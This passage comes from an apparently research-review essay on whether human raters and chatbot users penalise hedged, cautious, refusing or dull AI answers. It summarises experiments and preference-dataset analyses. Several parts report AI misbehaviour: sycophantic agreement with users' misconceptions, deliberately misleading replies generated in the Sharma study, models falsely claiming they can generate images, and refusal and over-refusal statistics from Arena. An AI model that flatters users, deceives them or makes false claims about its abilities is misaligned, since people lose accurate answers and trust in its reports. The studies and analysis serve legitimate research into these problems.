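The researchers then told everyone whether the answer had been right. Differences between the kinds of indicator disappeared, and correctness became by far the largest influence. Trust rose by 0.45 points among people told the answer was right and fell by 1.42 among those told it was wrong. Across both groups, trust fell more on average among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41). In earlier interviews for the same project, one user said that a confident mistake would make him "very mad". Another took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already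 verified its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

Preference data resembles the first set of ratings, because raters seldom learn the outcome. The later ratings suggest that the preference for confidence is weak, and that people who know the facts care much more about them. But the participants looked at a static screenshot and had nothing at stake, so they may have paid less attention to the indicators than they would in real use.

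People rated the medical answers as less accurate than the plant and maths answers. Every medical answer, correct or incorrect, ended by telling the user to consult a healthcare professional, and no plant or maths answer did. The referral could explain the lower ratings, but so could caution about medical advice from a chatbot.

### Relying on an answer and preferring it

A well-known experiment on hedges measured reliance rather than ratings. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game with an imaginary AI helper called Marvin. The questions were about national capitals that few people know. In the basic version, 25 players saw 106 questions and only the opening words of Marvin's reply to each, such as "I think it's". For each question, they decided whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later.

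Players relied on Marvin about 90% of the time both when he sounded certain and when he made a plain statement, with no wording about certainty. When he hedged, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time. "Rest, drink plenty and wait" is a plain statement, so if raters pass it over, a dislike of uncertainty is unlikely to be the reason.

A warning on an answer is meant to make players look it up, and a player who does so may still think it was the best answer Marvin could have given. The 90% figure for hedges is therefore not evidence of a penalty. The basic version of the game also had no right or wrong answers for players to see, so it offered no comparison between equally correct answers.

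Other versions of the game showed complete answers and kept score. Relying on Marvin earned a point if he was right and lost one if he was wrong, while looking up the answer earned nothing. If Marvin is right with probability p, relying on him is worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

points on average, so players should rely on him only when he is right more than half the time. When Marvin sounded certain only about correct answers and hedged only about wrong ones, players learned to use his wording almost perfectly. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of his confident answers and about 1% of his hedged ones.

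The researchers then had Marvin express the wrong level of confidence in five of the first 20 rounds. In one version he was confidently wrong, and in another he hedged answers that were right. Unnecessary hedging did more harm in the early rounds, when players made the right decision 66% of the time, compared with 76% when Marvin was overconfident. But once Marvin's wording matched his accuracy again, players who had seen too much hedging recovered to 98%, while those who had seen overconfidence reached only 86%.

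Zhou and colleagues describe players in the overconfident version as relying on Marvin too much. But Marvin's confident answers in those rounds were still right 66% of the time, so relying on all of them would have earned an average of about a third of a point per answer under the game's scoring. A player with no other information was right to trust those answers. As with the rater who can't practically check, trusting confident answers was a sensible rule that led to some bad decisions and many good ones.

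Unlike most raters, the players learned the result of their decision after each round, so they could discover that a hedge was honest or that a confident tone was unjustified. The groups were small and entirely American, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of players to filter out careless ones, so the near-perfect scores probably overstate how well people in general would do.

### The kinds of uncertainty people dislike

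Research on human advisers suggests that the wording of a hedge matters. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast an uncertain event. Afterward they rated the advice or, in two of the studies, chose between two advisers. They thought better of confident advisers than of those who said they were "not sure", but they did not dislike advisers who gave a range of outcomes, stated a numerical probability or said that one event was "more likely" than another.

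When participants had to choose, most preferred the adviser who included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's research summary *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. The one exception was that people disliked it when an adviser who otherwise seemed confident added "probably". Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later ran studies of confidence intervals, which give a range around a numerical estimate. In all but one study, people were at least as likely to replace their own forecast with the adviser's when the adviser gave an interval as when the adviser didn't.

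The studies suggest that people object mainly to advisers expressing doubt about their own knowledge, and less to their giving a range. For example, an assistant asked which day a cold will end could say "I'm not sure, but maybe in a week or so" or "Most people start to feel better within one to two weeks". Both answers admit that nobody can name the day, but raters should prefer the second. It is harder to predict how they would rate "Nobody can name the day; probably within two weeks", because it combines a firm statement with "probably", the one word that participants disliked.

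These results are evidence against a general dislike of uncertainty, but they come from studies of human advisers making forecasts. People know that future events are uncertain, so an adviser who admits it may seem honest. A question about a drug interaction has a definite answer, so giving a range or a probability may look like ignorance. Participants also rated the advice without knowing how the event would turn out, so the studies did not compare a hedged correct answer with a confident wrong one.

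The hedges in the trivia game were mostly about the speaker's own knowledge, such as "I'm not certain, but maybe". The low-confidence wording in the 2026 experiment combined a statement about the world, that sources disagree, with advice to check elsewhere. Warren and colleagues compared four confidence formats and found no significant difference in how accurate people thought the answers were, so their results don't show that one format avoids the penalty.

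### Choosing between right and wrong answers

Two studies from 2023 asked people to choose between answers when one could be right and the other wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user's mistake. They collected 266 misconceptions, including that climate change is a hoax and that waking a sleepwalker is dangerous. For each one, five crowdworkers compared a reply that agreed with the user to one that corrected the user and explained why, for a total of 1,330 comparisons. The workers were not allowed to check facts elsewhere.

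The workers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. The researchers estimated difficulty from how likely Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was to call the misconception true. This pattern fits the idea that raters choose by style when they can't tell which answer is right, but usually reject a well-written falsehood when they can.

The test was deliberately hard on the raters. The researchers told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 misleading replies to each misconception, and selected the one a reward model scored highest. Ordinary preference data will rarely contain wrong answers this persuasive. But the workers did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so they had less reason than a real user to enjoy being told they were right. The researchers also acknowledge that a few of the supposed misconceptions may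 have been true.

The correct answers in these pairs came with full explanations, so they weren't dull. The researchers did write some dull corrections, such as "I don't think that's right", but tested them only on the reward model used to train Claude 2, not on human raters. The misleading reply beat the dull correction 95% of the time. It usually lost to the full explanation, winning only 45% of the time even on the hardest misconceptions. For that model, at least, presentation affected whether the correct answer won. Human raters might have rated the dull corrections higher than the model did, or might have marked them down because a bare contradiction gives no reason to believe it.

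Later work qualifies the case about sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human choices and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The paper also cites 2026 research by Cheng and colleagues, which found that users can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their dealings with other people. These findings show that raters can reward something other than truth, but not that they penalize dull answers, because agreement with the user is a different quality from confidence, novelty or actionability.

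In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) compared human and ChatGPT answers to the same programming questions. The human answers came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and the ChatGPT answers came from the free version available at the time. Twelve programmers, most of them students, judged 56 pairs of answers. They could run code and consult documentation, but not look at the original Stack Overflow page.

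The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer about 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. The 77% figure is weak evidence that people choose attractive errors, because it depends heavily on which questions the researchers used. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. If the programmers had seen each question equally often and chosen without regard to correctness, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong. They preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so the difference between 63% and 77% is about three choices.

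The programmers failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time, even though they had the means to test them. They had 20 minutes to answer as many questions as they could, and averaged a little over four minutes on each pair of answers, including filling in the survey. In interviews, seven of the 12 attributed their mistakes to explanations that seemed logical, thorough and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between the programmers' familiarity with a topic and the errors they missed.

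The programmers still chose the human answer almost two-thirds of the time and rated human answers as more correct, concise and useful. In a separate sample of 2,000 questions, Kabir and colleagues found that human answers contained more tentative wording than ChatGPT's and more often included warnings about risks. The programmers therefore tended to prefer the more cautious group of answers. Human answers were also more often correct, so this doesn't show that programmers like caution, but any penalty for caution was too weak to outweigh the advantage in correctness.

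Some of the programmers' reasons were unrelated to confidence. Four liked ChatGPT's polite and well-structured writing, while two preferred the casual style of the human answers. One said of an answer, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". A rater who enjoys being taught may favour a full explanation over a short correct answer.

### Novel ideas before and after a trial

Evidence on novelty comes from research proposals, which differ somewhat from everyday advice. In an earlier study, experts rated ideas for AI research as more novel when a language model wrote them than when human experts did. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. The team assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's chosen topics. Each project took about 100 hours on average and ended in a short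 paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

Before anyone tried them, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on novelty (5.8 against 4.9 out of 10), excitement (5.7 against 4.4) and expected effectiveness (6.0 against 4.8). After people tried them, the AI ideas' scores fell to 4.7 for novelty, 3.9 for excitement and 4.1 for effectiveness, while the human ideas' scores on all three barely changed. The overall score of the AI ideas fell from 5.4 to 3.4, and that of the human ideas from 4.6 to 4.0.

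After the trial, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but there were so few projects that the lead could be due to chance when each idea is treated as a single data point. The evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores is statistically much stronger. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, so the comparison with human researchers is out of date. The reviewers' difficulty in judging untested ideas depends less on the particular model.

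The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before the trial, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that this was hard to predict. Afterwards, reviewers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and weak experimental design. One reviewer had been excited by a plan to recruit native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, but excluding those ideas from the analysis did not change the main result.

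The study provides some of the before-and-after evidence that is missing for advice such as "rest and wait". Experts with time to think overestimated ideas that looked new and exciting, and corrected themselves only when they saw the outcome. The average reviewer spent 52 minutes on each finished project, far longer than a paid rater spends on a pair of answers. A rater is therefore unlikely to see the weaknesses of a little-known sleep trick in advance.

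But the researchers did not vary novelty by itself. AI ideas may have scored well because of bigger promises, grander experiments or more impressive language. Research ideas are also supposed to be new, so reviewers are right to reward novelty. Someone who asks how to sleep better wants advice that works, and familiar advice can work well. The study therefore shows that attractive novelty can inflate expectations, but not whether raters mark down correct advice because they have heard it before.

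### Which dull answers remain untested

The experiments bear on the two forms of the penalty as follows:

| Study | What made one answer more attractive | Correctness held fixed? | Form of the penalty tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* | Assertive style | No | Neither directly |
| Warren and colleagues | High stated confidence | Yes | Weak, and indirectly strong |
| Zhou and colleagues | Certain or plain wording | No | Neither; it measured reliance |
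| *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* | Confident advice | Outcome unknown to participants | Close to weak |
| Sharma and colleagues | Persuasive agreement | No, right against wrong | Strong, but the correct answer was not dull |
| Kabir and colleagues | Polished, thorough writing | No | Partly strong |
| Si and colleagues | Apparent novelty, among other things | No | Neither |

Nearly all the direct evidence concerns hedged answers. None of the experiments compared advice to do nothing with an equally correct plan of action, compared standard advice with equally correct but novel advice, or tested clarifying questions. Referrals appeared only as a fixed line in the medical answers of the 2026 experiment. Simple admissions of ignorance appeared mostly among the refusals in the 2023 experiment, on tasks where they were rarely the right reply.

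## What existing preference datasets show

Most of the experiments tested hedged answers. Preference datasets cover more kinds of dull answer because their raters compared whatever the assistants wrote, including cautious advice, clarifying questions and replies that gave the reader nothing to do. But the answers in these datasets differ in many ways, and none of the analyses below held correctness fixed.

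### Counting hedges

Zhou and colleagues, who ran the trivia game with Marvin, also searched four datasets behind an open reward model for phrases that express doubt or certainty. Two of the datasets came from OpenAI, one came from Anthropic, and the fourth, judging by its name, was partly synthetic. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Confident phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% versus 2.72%).

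Every comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so we can calculate rough win rates from these shares. Texts with a hedge won about 47% of the time, or 4.47 / (4.47 + 5.02), and texts with a confident phrase won about 48% of the time. Raters had a small bias against hedging, but they did not reward confident phrases either.

Raters preferred plain statements, choosing them 9% more often than texts with confident phrases. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones. Depending on whether those figures are percentage points or ratios, raters chose hedged texts in about 46% to 48% of these comparisons. No single scale from doubtful to certain fits all three results. If raters preferred plain statements to confident and hedged texts by the same margin, the Bradley-Terry formula gives those two equal scores, so raters should have chosen them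 equally often, but they chose confident texts more. Perhaps the prompts differed between the three comparisons.

In uncontrolled data like these, even this small bias against hedged answers could come entirely from a preference for correct ones. In another part of the same work, nine models from 2023 answered multiple-choice questions, mostly with instructions to show how certain they were. They were right 53% of the time when they sounded certain and 32% of the time when they hedged. Suppose a rater who knew every answer compared a certain reply with a hedged one, picking the correct reply if only one was right and choosing at random otherwise. If the two replies' errors were independent, that rater would choose the hedged reply only about 40% of the time. The raters in the four datasets chose hedged replies more often than that, though the comparison is loose because the models and tasks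 were different.

### A method for finding unexpected preferences

Counting phrases can only detect patterns a researcher thought to look for. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used software to identify how paired answers tend to differ in seven datasets, then checked which differences were associated with an answer being preferred.

They first converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's gives a numerical description of how the two differ. For "rest and wait" and the five-step cold regimen, that description would mix differences in the advice, the promise of relief, the tone and the layout.

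A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then separates the mixture by learning to rebuild each difference from a limited set of features. It had 32 features for each dataset and could use only about four of them on an average pair, which encourages each feature to capture one recognisable contrast. A feature's value, z, is positive when answer A has more of it, negative when answer B does, and zero when it doesn't distinguish the two answers.

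The features come without names. To name each one, the researchers gave GPT-5 five pairs with high values of z and asked what distinguished the answers. They repeated this to get five candidate descriptions. They then tested each description on 300 other pairs by having a smaller model judge, from the description alone, which answer fitted it better. They kept the best description, but dropped the feature if those judgements didn't reliably track z. On average, they kept about 20 of the 32 features.

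Finally, they fitted a regression to the raters' choices, one feature at a time:

P(A wins) = σ(α + β × z + γ × ℓ)

Here ℓ is the difference in word count between the answers, α is a constant, and β measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning. Including ℓ adjusts β for differences in length, which removes one of the main obstacles to studying dull answers.

The researchers report each effect as the win rate of answers that have more of a feature than their rival, minus the win rate of answers that have less. They put the answers in random order, so an effect of −14 points means that answers with more of the feature win about 43% of the time and their rivals 57%. The implied reward gap is −0.28, as in the made-up example of "rest and wait" against the regimen.

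The features correspond to reasons raters give. In one dataset, some raters explained their choices in writing. At least one of the four features most active in the pair of responses matched the stated reason for 60% of those explanations, compared with 33% for four features picked at random.

### Results for and against dull answers

Movva and colleagues focus on five datasets with very different raters. Anthropic built HH-RLHF in 2022 from crowdworkers' choices. Chatbot Arena records votes by visitors to its public site. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment were asked to hold conversations guided by their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, while for Community Alignment one model wrote four answers with deliberately different values. The Reddit data consist of votes on human-written comments. The researchers used only pairs in which the winning comment had at least ten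 upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser.

The table gives the main results that bear on dull answers. The complete lists of features appear in an earlier version of the paper, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), *What's In My Human Feedback?*

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Effect (points) | Approximate win rate | Share of pairs | For dull answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 43% | 23% | Bad |
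| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 40% | 22% | Bad |
| Community Alignment | Actionable steps, not abstract mindset advice | +17 | 59% | 15% | Bad |
| Reddit | Definitive answer | +8 | 54% | 12% | Bad |
| Community Alignment | Traditional, cautious choices | +17 | 59% | 20% | Good |
| Community Alignment | Off-the-beaten-path options | −7 | 47% | 13% | Good |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions, not neutrality | −8 | 46% | 23% | Good |
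| PRISM | Emotional support, not actionable advice | +7 | 54% | 11% | Good |

When many features are tested, some will show impressive results by luck, so the researchers set a stricter threshold for datasets with more features. In Community Alignment, 29 of 31 features passed, and the effects in the table are far larger than the ones most likely to have failed. Only 7 of Arena's 22 features passed, but the −21 effect is the second largest in that dataset, and its feature occurs in many pairs. The researchers describe the HH-RLHF result and PRISM's result on definitive opinions as real preferences.

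The other two results are less certain. Reddit's +8 probably passed the cutoff, since it comes about ninth in a rough ranking by size and frequency, and 12 of the 25 Reddit features passed. PRISM's +7 for emotional support deserves little weight because it falls close to the cutoff, which 13 of 23 features passed.

### Uncertainty in addition to an answer or instead of one

The largest penalties for dull answers involve uncertainty, but these results don't separate uncertainty from evasion. When Movva and colleagues repeated the HH-RLHF analysis with a different embedding model, one feature covered answers that deflect a question by "expressing confusion or lack of knowledge". An honest "I don't know" would fit that description, but so would an early chatbot's failure to understand the question, which raters should mark down.

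The Arena feature includes disclaimers, hypotheticals and claims attributed to other people. It may also overlap with refusals, which Arena users vote against even more heavily. The regression for each feature controls only for length, so the −21 doesn't separate the effect of caution from any effect of declining the request.

PRISM gives a better idea of what raters object to. Its raters took 8 points off for definitive opinions, 10 for expressing uncertainty instead of answering, and 14 for declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic. Many of these conversations were about subjects such as abortion and religion, on which a definitive opinion is seldom the correct answer. Raters seem to have wanted the assistant to engage with the question and give a balanced view.

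Results from a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF are similar. Movva and colleagues found an effect of +9 for giving definitive guidance instead of hedging or refusing, and +3 for using tentative language instead of assertive statements, so tentative wording did no visible harm. Only 7 of the 16 features in this dataset passed the significance test. The +9 is near the cutoff and the +3 is probably noise. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the studies of human advisers, in which people accepted uncertainty if the adviser also gave a forecast.

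"It depends" answers also did reasonably well. In Community Alignment, saying that the answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances had an effect of +1. One rater there, comparing answers about language requirements for jobs, preferred one suggesting that intermediate skills would do for most positions, while senior or research roles might need an advanced level. The rater called another answer "too strict". The preferred answer is more useful than a bare "it depends" because the reader learns what the requirement depends on.

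*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied a similar method to 27,734 pairs pooled from Community Alignment, Arena and PRISM. One feature contrasted concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes with flexibility or "embracing uncertainty", and human raters leaned towards the latter. This is evidence against a general preference for confidence, but the feature combines several qualities, and the raters may have been rejecting rigid procedures.

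The datasets also provide evidence on clarifying questions:

- In HH-RLHF, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question had an effect of +7. But a feature that combined targeted questions with concrete suggestions and resources had an effect of +6, and avoiding a generic "tell me more" had one of +4.
- In PRISM, asking a follow-up question had an effect of −5.
- On Reddit, comments that asked no follow-up questions fared worse, by 9 points.

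These results suggest that answers lose votes for asking a question when the question is vague or takes the place of help. If someone asks whether they can add a cold remedy to their tablets, a bare "That depends" would probably do worse than "That depends on whether your tablets contain paracetamol; which ones are they?" It may also matter that on Reddit, unlike in a chat, other readers can answer in the meantime, so a question doesn't delay the person seeking help much.

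### Practical advice

Community Alignment provides the strongest evidence that raters reward actionability. Other results are much weaker, and some go the other way:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Practical suggestions, without ethical or philosophical reframing | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Actionable steps, not abstract mindset advice | +17 |
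| HH-RLHF | No actionable advice or instructions | −2 |
| PRISM | Concrete, actionable suggestions | −1 |
| Reddit | Concrete, actionable advice | 0 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement, not concrete guidance | +10 |

The Community Alignment effects are large, but they don't involve advice to do nothing. The losing answers offered reflections on mindset, ethics or society to people who had asked for something practical, such as how to build a website. By contrast, "Rest, drink plenty and wait" is a practical answer, even though it requires very little. The same raters also favoured gradual preparation before taking action, by 13 points, so they were not simply choosing the boldest plan.

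The Reddit and PRISM results may reflect what people wanted from those conversations. Someone who describes a breakup on Reddit may prefer another person's story to a list of steps, and a rater may have read many lists already. The effect of actionable advice therefore depends heavily on the setting, so it would be a mistake to apply Community Alignment's +17 to medical or financial questions.

Restraint could more plausibly be the correct answer in legal advice. Wedgwood and colleagues found that voters in Reddit's legal-advice section favoured self-directed action, such as lawsuits or surveillance technology, over answers that clarified the facts or explained formal processes. If that preference is real, it is the most direct evidence in these datasets that people favour action over restraint. Voters also liked automated comments that, much like referrals, pointed to outside resources.

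There is reason to be cautious about both findings. On the study's two Reddit topics, voters agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 only about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 70% on the pooled data and the 50% expected by chance. Reddit voters may consistently choose the responses the model rates lower. But if the winners and losers in the Reddit data were accidentally swapped, 70% agreement would appear as 30%, and every preference attributed to the voters would be backwards.

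### Familiar advice and familiar wording

The preference for novelty has the least support of the three suspected preferences. Community Alignment raters favoured traditional, cautious choices by 17 points and marked down off-the-beaten-path options by 7. If these results carry over to sleep advice, raters should prefer a recommendation to keep a regular bedtime over a little-known trick.

The −7 could instead reflect irrelevant suggestions. In the same dataset, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had an effect of −34, even though about three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically left-leaning or centrist. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the model recommended renting or buying second-hand. Since one model had to write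 four answers with different values, some of its unusual travel suggestions may have been just as irrelevant. Tastes also varied. The effect of traditional, cautious choices differed between countries, and one rater loved the idea of an "alternative lifestyle in the bohemian quarter".

*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) makes a related claim, that raters prefer familiar text whatever it recommends, and calls this typicality bias. According to Nik Khah and Bahreini's summary in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), the paper argues that this bias in human preference data partly explains why trained models write in such a narrow range of styles.

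Nik Khah and Bahreini measure how familiar a text's wording is by running it through a language model and recording the probability the model gave each token (a word or piece of a word) based on the preceding text. A text's score is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. A text whose tokens all had a 50% probability would score 0.69, and one whose tokens all had a 25% probability would score 1.39. "Keep a regular bedtime" should score lower than "Give your pillow office hours", although the advice is the same. An answer can also explain a little-known trick in familiar wording.

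This explains how raters can prefer familiar answers and still dislike dull ones. As an illustration, if the Community Alignment and HH-RLHF effects were separate and additive, an answer would gain 0.14 on the reward scale for familiar advice, gain 0.34 for including steps to follow, and lose 0.28 for expressing uncertainty. However, these effects come from different datasets, and nobody has tested them together.

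- The standard sleep routine and the little-known trick both give the reader steps to follow. The routine comes out 0.14 ahead and wins about 54% of the time.
- "Rest and wait" has the advantage of familiarity over an unusual cold regimen, but lacks its steps. It ends up 0.20 behind and wins about 45% of the time.
- With "I'm not sure, but" at the front, "rest and wait" falls 0.48 behind and wins about 38% of the time.

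Raters like these would not be bored by standard advice. They would still pass over the dull answer in the other two cases.

Typicality bias may also reflect a preference for text that makes sense, since text to which a model assigns low probability is often incoherent. The bland style of trained models is weak evidence about raters, too. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of small open models through training and used an unrelated model to measure how unpredictable their stories were. Unpredictability fell by 9% in one family and 25% in the other when the models learned to imitate example answers. It did not fall further at the next stage, when they learned from ranked pairs.

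### What the correctness filter leaves out

Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, but kept doubtful cases. They removed these prompts because correctness might dominate the votes and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Wedgwood and colleagues removed similar prompts from their pooled data.

The filter makes sense for studying taste, but it removes many of the questions that could most easily show whether raters prefer engaging but false answers to boring but correct ones. Among the remaining prompts, some answers are better informed than others, and the analysis doesn't record which. The effects are therefore evidence about style and content. They don't establish even the weak form of the penalty, because the losing answers may have been less accurate or useful.

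A modest difference in quality would be enough to produce the HH-RLHF result. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that raters pick the correct answer 70% of the time when only one of the two is correct, and split evenly otherwise. Suppose also that they neither like nor dislike uncertainty. If only the direct answer were correct in 35% of pairs, and both or neither were correct in the rest, the uncertain answer would win 0.65 × 50% + 0.35 × 30%, or 43% of the time, which is an effect of −14 points with no penalty for dullness.

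HH-RLHF is also the dataset that the features explain worst. The researchers compared how well the features and a trained reward model predicted raters' choices. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing in Arena, but only 30% in HH-RLHF. The researchers suggest that part of the gap may come from information the features can't easily capture, such as whether an answer is correct for its prompt. If so, HH-RLHF raters were responding to correctness in ways that the −14 does not reflect.

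Raters' own scores for correctness don't settle the question. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which people's judgements of an answer's correctness matched their judgements of its overall quality almost perfectly. They may have cared a great deal about correctness, or they may have liked an answer and assumed it was correct, much as the crowdworkers in the 2023 experiment rated irrelevant texts as less factual.

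The distinction matters less for a reward model because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature that predicts votes without causing them. If uncertain answers in HH-RLHF lost because they were unhelpful, a reward model could still learn to penalize uncertainty everywhere, including on questions where it is the honest answer. They name this as a risk of training on HH-RLHF. Elsewhere, they used a feature they had discovered to relabel harmful votes.

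### How far raters disagree

An average can also hide people who like dull answers. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind two datasets that developers usually see only in combined form. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, MultiPref scored 0.27 and HelpSteer2 scored 0.39.

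The researchers read samples of these disputed pairs to find out why the raters disagreed. A disagreement could have several causes. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, ambiguous prompts to 20% and 22%, and errors, including invented facts, to 14% and 24%. Raters disagreed more often about length than about errors, although everyone may have missed some errors.

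MultiPref raters disagreed over two answers to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discussed the factors to consider in 356 words, while the other was 53 words long and began by noting that the choice depends on personal preference. If a developer kept only the majority's choice, the data would no longer show that some raters preferred the other answer.

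Raters disagree more about some features of answers than others. Using the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature's effect varied between raters. Most raters preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The average preference for practical suggestions over philosophical reframing was about as strong, but it varied only half as much. If individual effects follow a bell curve, as their model assumes, only about 4% of raters would prefer philosophical reframing. Recruiting a more varied group of raters might therefore change how an assistant formats its answers without increasing raters' preference for abstract ones.

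HelpSteer2's public release leaves out pairs on which raters disagreed strongly. This is a sensible way to remove unreliable labels, but a mild distaste for dull answers would also show up mostly as disagreement. If four raters each had a 43% chance of choosing the dull answer, all four would agree only about 14% of the time. Such filters can therefore remove some of the pairs most useful for measuring a mild penalty.

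## Ratings from users and patients in real use

Most raters in the studies so far judged answers to questions that someone else had chosen. People who use an assistant or see a doctor usually ask about their own problems, so they know what they wanted. Nobody pays them by the task or gives them rules about what to reward. If paid raters choose lively answers because they have little at stake, real users should choose better. But a person who hoped for a remedy has more reason to resent being told to wait. Most users and patients rate an answer within minutes, so they know no more than a paid rater about how the advice turned out.

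### Refusals on Arena

Chatbot Arena is the largest public source of such votes. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), visitors write their own prompts and can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie, or both bad. They learn the models' names only after voting, so they can't vote based on a model's reputation. Some visitors presumably don't have a real problem to solve and type in a riddle just to test the models.

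The strongest preference that Movva and colleagues found on Arena was against refusals, with an effect of −31 points. An answer that refused more than its rival won about a third of the time. The researchers read the clearest examples and found correct refusals of toxic requests, often paired with a rival answer that supplied the unsafe content. These refusals differ from dull but correct advice such as "see a doctor" or "rest and wait", so the −31 figure can't be applied to such advice.

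In some pairs from the same analysis, one model claimed that it could generate images and the other admitted that it couldn't. The claims did 3 points worse than the admissions, a difference small enough to be noise. Most of the claims were probably false, since the models were answering in text. If so, honest admissions did about as well as appealing false claims. But voters could easily see that no picture had appeared, so the result may not apply to claims that are harder to check.

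Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, separated ethical refusals from technical ones, such as those due to a lack of information or ability. He also distinguished refusals from disclaimers, which state a limitation but still attempt an answer. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand to train a classifier, which was right on 88% of answers it had not seen, and applied it to 49,938 single-question Arena comparisons. The last column below leaves out ties so that its figures are comparable with the win rates in earlier sections.

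| Type of answer | Example | Won | Lost | Tied | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The capital of France is Paris | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | I don't encourage gambling, but here are the formulas | 38% | 34% | 28% | 53% |
| Technical disclaimer | I can't be sure of the team's lineup, but it could be this one | 30% | 39% | 31% | 43% |
| Technical refusal | I can't give the gold price because I have no live data | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% |
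| Ethical refusal | I can't help you hack a computer | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |

Technical disclaimers resemble hedged answers, and technical refusals resemble "I don't know". Under the Bradley-Terry formula, their win rates correspond to reward gaps of about −0.26 for disclaimers and −1.06 for refusals. Arena users appear to mind a missing answer about four times as much as an answer with a caveat. This agrees with the PRISM results on responses that express uncertainty instead of answering.

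Some of the difference could arise because weaker models apologise more. Pasch therefore adjusted for which two models were competing, the length of their answers and how closely each answer matched the prompt. Technical disclaimers still lowered the chance of an outright win by 10 percentage points, and technical refusals by 21. Ethical disclaimers lowered it by 7 points, although they do well in the table. This is partly because some of the answers they competed against were refusals. Against normal answers, ethical disclaimers won only 27% of the time.

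None of these figures control for correctness. A model without live data is right to say that it doesn't know today's gold price, and if its rival invents a price, a vote for the rival shows the strong form of the penalty. But Pasch also counts it as a technical refusal when a model wrongly says it can't do a task, and that answer deserves to lose. The 26% therefore mixes sensible votes with possible mistakes.

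He came closer to testing correctness with ethical refusals, by using OpenAI's moderation software to flag prompts. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of the time and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged ones won 7% and lost 55%. Voters were somewhat more forgiving when there was a better reason to refuse, but refusals still lost far more often than they won.

Pasch also looked at how models phrased their refusals. Longer ethical refusals did better, gaining 9 points for each standard deviation of length. For technical refusals, such as when a model lacks live data, extra length made no reliable difference, and staying close to the user's question helped by only 2.5 points. Partial answers may work better than refusals, at least for potentially harmful requests. *Let Them Down Easy!*, a study of 480 people by Zheng, Hu and colleagues, found that giving general information without actionable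 details cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals.

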